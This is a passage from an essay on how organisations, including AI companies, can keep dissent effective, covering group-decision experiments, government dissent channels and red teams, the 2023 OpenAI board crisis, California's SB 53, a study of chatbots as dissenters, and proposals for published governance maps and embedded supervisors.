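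Real disagreement also does better among employees and managers. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 of them into groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the plan they already favour, and a member who preferred another plan reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. The effect seems to come largely from making members less confident.

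In the 2006 experiment on hidden profiles, 135 groups of three each chose among four job candidates, with the facts split among the members in most groups. When all three members started out preferring the same wrong candidate, only 7% of groups chose the right one. When members preferred different wrong candidates, 26% did, an improvement that was only just statistically significant. When members disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate, 62% of groups chose correctly.

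Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for like-minded groups. Four of the like-minded groups mentioned no facts about the best candidate. It made no difference whether one member dissented or all three preferred different candidates, so a board may need only one person who disagrees. But a dissenter who favored the wrong candidate helped only some of the time, and about three-quarters of the groups without a supporter of the best candidate still failed.

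A captured board has a harder problem than any of these groups because none of its members disagree, or none will admit it. The board can easily assign someone to play the critic, but a sincere critic has to come from outside the organization or from its lower ranks.

### Official dissenters in government

The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, after employees protested against the invasion of Cambodia. Diplomats can use it to send policy disagreements to the secretary of state's planning staff. The staff have to reply and the department's rules forbid reprisals, but the best-known messages had little effect.

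| Message | What the signers wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, from the consulate in Dhaka, often counted as the first | Condemnation of the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh | No change of policy, and Richard Nixon's administration recalled the consul general, Archer Blood |
| 2016, 51 officials | Air strikes on Syria's government | Barack Obama ordered none |
| 2017, about 1,000 officials | An end to the ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries | Donald Trump's spokesman said they could "get with the program or they can go" |
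| July 2021, 23 officials in Kabul | A faster evacuation, because the Afghan government might soon fall | Flights began that month, but officials had already been planning them |

This list probably makes the channel look worse than it is. The messages are confidential, and people are more likely to leak one that their superiors have ignored. If a message changed a visa rule, the public may never have heard of it. Still, on the largest questions the secretary can read a message, send a polite reply and leave the policy unchanged. Dissenters outside such a channel have less protection. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticising its leadership.

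A red team attacks its own side's plans or systems to find their faults. The CIA created its Red Cell within days of the September 2001 attacks to write papers that challenged accepted views. A year later, American intelligence agencies still wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A review before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden worked better. A fresh team of analysts judged how likely it was that he was in the house, and their estimates ranged from roughly 40% to 75%. Obama knew how uncertain bin Laden's presence was when he ordered the raid.

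Red teams can have a doctrine of their own. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outsiders chosen for their hawkish views, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it still suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Many of its warnings turned out to be exaggerated.

After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its own assessments, nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra* (Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary"). The department still existed when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in a surprise attack on 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan,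 but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

That analyst dissented sincerely and had good evidence, so sincerity isn't enough if a superior can dismiss the warning. One disaster can't show that the department was useless, because nobody counts the attacks it may have helped prevent. But it does show that an organisation can have a permanent devil's advocate for 50 years and still repeat the kind of error that led it to create one.

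### Has dissent changed decisions at AI companies?

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so because the non-profit board controlled the company. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

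The staff reversed the board's decision in less than a week. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary for Brookings, interprets the episode as a sign that AI researchers hold more power than their bosses. He cites an AI technologist who told him that perhaps 100 people in the world could make a state-of-the-art model, so a company would struggle to replace them. He concedes that there may be no single employee who can stop a release.

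But the employees used their power to restore a leader rather than restrain him. Many also had a financial motive, because a planned share sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion, depended on its survival. A staff revolt therefore checks leaders only when the staff disagree with them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some dissenters at frontier developers. A company may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors. Engineers who don't work on safety get less protection, as does anyone who goes to a journalist. The law doesn't require directors to act on the reports, and because the reports are confidential,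 outsiders can't tell whether one has changed a decision.

There is a stronger case that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had an effect. Days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace of AI development. He also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match this. But Amodei may already have been planning the essay, and AP reported that some critics thought the chief executives were courting investors and voters. The pledges also didn't include the power to stop a release.

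In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". If the researchers are right, the company punished dissent, which is the second mark of capture, and if OpenAI is right, this was ordinary discipline. Both could be true, because the details of a safety problem are nearly always sensitive, and a company with a strict rule about them can justify firing almost anyone who describes one in public. Either way, their colleagues will probably be more careful, and there is no public sign that the episode changed a decision about a model.

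David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the voluntary White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". He said new generations of models were now coming weeks apart. A State Department official might wait longer than that for an answer to a dissent message.

By October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing evaluators in. Companies can withdraw the access they give evaluators, and Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that such arrangements leave evaluators open to pressure from the company.

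### An AI system as the dissenter

A language model has no salary to lose, so it could be used to raise doubts that junior staff keep to themselves. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the juniors believed the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus. The groups used text chat to discuss whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer the safe option and the junior a bold one.

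Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, a chatbot asked a question after every eight messages to challenge the majority. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this. Juniors then rated the experience from 1 to 7.

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI challenged the majority | AI also passed on the junior's views |
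|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors who used the secret channel wrote more but felt less safe, apparently because they watched the seniors ignore their opinions and couldn't defend them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The plain challenger made juniors happier, and one said it had helped not to be the only person who stood out.

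About 80% of the final decisions across the experiment matched the seniors' preference, and the chatbots did little to change that. The choices had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether deferring to the seniors was a mistake. Only 12 juniors tried each version, and people playing roles for 20 minutes may not behave like executives. But the result fits Nemeth's, since everybody knows that a chatbot that always objects is an assigned devil's advocate. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to answer the chatbot's question before the vote, which would at least make it harder to ignore.

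### Publishing who can refuse a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish a "governance map" that names who can stop a training run or a release, who can override that person, and who would hear about the override. For each of these, the developer should give a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. They reviewed what AI companies had promised by October 2026 and found none that had described an outsider with the power to stop anything.

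Publishing the map requires no agreement with rivals and reveals little about the technology. It wouldn't stop a release by itself, but a leader who wanted to remove a named person's veto would have to do so publicly or leave the published map inaccurate.

Their next step is a contract that puts a supervisor inside each company, as bank supervisors work inside banks. A common fund would pay the supervisors, so no company could stop paying one who disagreed with it. Supervisors would take concerns to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, and could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set capability level. They would not pass on the names of employees who had objected.

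Bank supervision can also fail. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor working every day inside an AI company might also come to share the company's beliefs, which is a reason to rotate supervisors.

### Which remedies could a captured leader switch off?

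The table ranks the remedies by the evidence that they improve or change decisions, with the best supported at the top.

| Remedy | Evidence | Could a captured leader switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Members who really disagree | Good, from experiments with a correct answer | Yes, by choosing who joins and who stays |
| A leader who speaks last | Fairly good, from experiments on directive leaders | Yes, at any meeting |
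| Assigned devil's advocate | Fair: better than no critic, worse than a sincere one | Yes, or keep it as a ritual |
| Red team | Mixed, from a few famous cases | Yes, by ignoring it or choosing its members |
| Dissent channel | Weak on large questions, unknown on small ones | Partly: it can stay open and have no effect |
| Outside supervisor with power to stop a release | Untested in AI, mixed in banking | Only with difficulty, if a law sets its powers and pay |
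| Whistleblower law | Too new to judge | No, but the leader can ignore the warnings |
| AI dissenter | One small experiment, with little effect on decisions | Yes |

The remedies with the strongest evidence are mostly the easiest to abandon. This is partly because changes to how a meeting is run are easier to test than laws, which experimenters can't randomly assign to companies. The lack of evidence for an outside supervisor therefore doesn't mean it would fail.

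The most promising option is a sincere dissenter whom the leader didn't choose and can't remove. Brookings suggests that staff at AI companies could elect a representative to the board, though OpenAI's staff would almost certainly have elected a supporter of Altman in November 2023. Anthropic's trust, which already chooses four of the company's seven directors, could give one of those seats to someone who thinks the race to superintelligence is a mistake.
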